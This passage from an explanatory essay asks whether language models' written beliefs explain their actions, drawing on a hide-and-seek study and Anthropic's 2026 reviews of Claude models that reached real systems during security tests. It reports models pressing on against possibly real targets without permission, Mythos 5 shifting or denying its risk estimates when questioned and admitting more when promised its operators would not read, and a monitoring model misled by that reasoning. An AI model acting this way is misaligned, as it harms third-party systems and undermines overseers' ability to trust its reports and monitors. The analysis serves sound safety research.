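The comparison of the players' notes with their play is more informative. After a player first wrote down a label for an opponent, the player's raising, bet sizes and folding changed about twice as much as they did around arbitrary hands for players without notes. But a direct before-and-after test of this change was not statistically significant. The labels were right about the direction of an opponent's habits in 31 of 56 cases (55%), about what chance would give, though more emphatic labels did tend to describe more unusual opponents. Since all the players were copies of one model, there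 may have been few real differences to notice.

Even an accurate note of this kind describes only a strategy. One player wrote that an opponent, Doyle, folded to aggression, and then bluffed him successfully with a weak hand. The note would be just as useful whether Doyle was timid or losing on purpose.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested a language model's stated beliefs against a known answer, using repeated hide-and-seek instead of poker. The game has two hiding places, and the seeker wins a round by choosing the same place as the hider. The model played against simple programs, some of which kept an explicit estimate of what the model would do next. If a hiding program predicts that the model will look on the left, the program will probably hide on the right, so a model that knew this prediction would look on the right.

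OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was poor at inferring these beliefs from past rounds. Its reports had a typical error of about 16 percentage points, while always answering 50% would have given an error of about 11. When Xie and colleagues gave it the program's true belief, it picked the better hiding place in 52 of 54 decisions, compared with 36 when it relied on its own report. It could evidently use a belief that it could not work out, although Xie and colleagues note that a simple rule about which way the belief pointed would have been enough to make these choices.

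Good play didn't require accurate beliefs either. With only two places to choose from, every forecast above 50% leads to the same choice, so a player can win with badly wrong probabilities. Xie and colleagues improved a smaller model's play by training it, but the model, Qwen2.5-7B, still gave forecasts and belief reports that were worse than a constant guess. In another training run, the model's stated forecasts and choices agreed more than 99% of the time, but the forecasts were again worse than a constant guess.

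### Whether written reasoning explains an action

When a model's forecast agrees with its choice, the model may have chosen because of the forecast, or it may have chosen some other way and written a forecast to match. Carol and Dave, who fold the same Queens for opposite reasons, could both write "I'm probably beaten" in their notebooks, Carol because she believes it and Dave to hide that he is losing on purpose.

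An experimenter can test whether a written belief affects choices by changing it. If someone replaced "Doyle folds to aggression" with "Doyle never folds" and the player stopped bluffing, that would show the note was one cause of the bluffs. Giving GPT-5.4 a true belief was an experiment of this sort. It worked better than giving it beliefs shuffled among decisions, so the content made a difference. But this only shows how the model uses a belief it is given. When the model writes its own, it may leave out something else that affected the choice, or it may have produced the belief to fit a choice it was already likely to make.

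### A false belief or recklessness

Anthropic faced this problem in 2026, after Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the models' actions largely to a false belief that the systems were part of the exercise. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

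Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that judgement. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based "solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified going on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. If the models had simply made an honest mistake, better isolation and clearer instructions would largely deal with it, but a reckless model needs different training because it may be careless elsewhere too.

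The most serious case involved the model Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from that run to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only 1% of cases.

Some of this gap is reasonable. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model only mentioned the matter when it came up. The original model also had instructions saying that everything was simulated, and good simulations contain realistic details. But many weak signs together should change a belief. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure of a simulation, and then sees ten independent signs that are each twice as likely in the real world, should end up thinking the two about equally likely. Mythos 5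 instead became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. It did so in about 88% of test answers shortly after it had settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it carried out the plan, after much more evidence. This fairly strongly supports the charge of biased reasoning, although part of the drop came when the system condensed the model's earlier context.

To test the charge of recklessness, Anthropic edited the transcripts and ran the models again from the same point. If a false belief explains an action, correcting the belief should change the action. The measures differ between models, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

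| Model | What Anthropic added | Carried on before | Carried on after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| An internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the system was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |

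Opus 4.7 already correctly believed that its target was real, but it assumed it had permission, and it mostly stopped when the notice contradicted that assumption. So its belief about permission affected its actions, though it had hardly considered whether it had permission before the notice. The research model also acted differently when its belief changed, at least when Anthropic wrote the new belief into its reasoning.

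Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. The added signs raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it carried on as often as before, which looks reckless. However, when Anthropic added a line saying plainly that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

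A cautious model with a badly mistaken belief could behave in the same way. Suppose a model values finishing the task at 1 and counts harming a real system as a loss of H. If it assigns probability p to the system being real, it carries on when p × H is below 1. A model with an H of 10 would carry on after the signs raised p from 1% to 5%. A model that cared much less about the harm, with an H of 1.5, would carry on even after they raised p from 10% to 60%. Both might write that the system could be real, and both would stop once they were certain. Anthropic can use the experiment to tell them apart only if it knows how far the signs moved p.

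Asking the model for p did not settle this. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. Of the cases where it had admitted some risk, it responded to this sort of question by denying any risk in 56%, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when promised that its operators would not read the answer, and 13% of the time without that promise. The model's answers seemed to depend on more than its belief, like Alice's reports of her chances when she has money on the hand.

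Mythos 5's failure to check is better evidence of a fault. With an H of 10 and a 5% chance of real harm, going ahead is worth 0.5 on average, while checking first and stopping if the system is real is worth 0.95. The research model spent a long time running such checks, even if it drew the wrong conclusion from them, but Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically. Either it assigned real harm a much lower probability than the evidence supported, or it cared too little about that harm. An honest and careful mistake is therefore unlikely, but the evidence does not show how much of the fault lay in the model's beliefs and how much in its values.

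Anthropic also looked inside the model, using a tool that turns its internal activity into written descriptions. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the description indicated that they were real. The model might have held a belief that it did not express. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. Armstrong's question about h₂ applies here too, because a description containing the word "real" doesn't show that the activity behind it works as a belief. To show that, researchers would need to find that the activity grew stronger with good evidence, and that changing it changed what the model did.

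Written reasoning can also mislead an automated reader. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.
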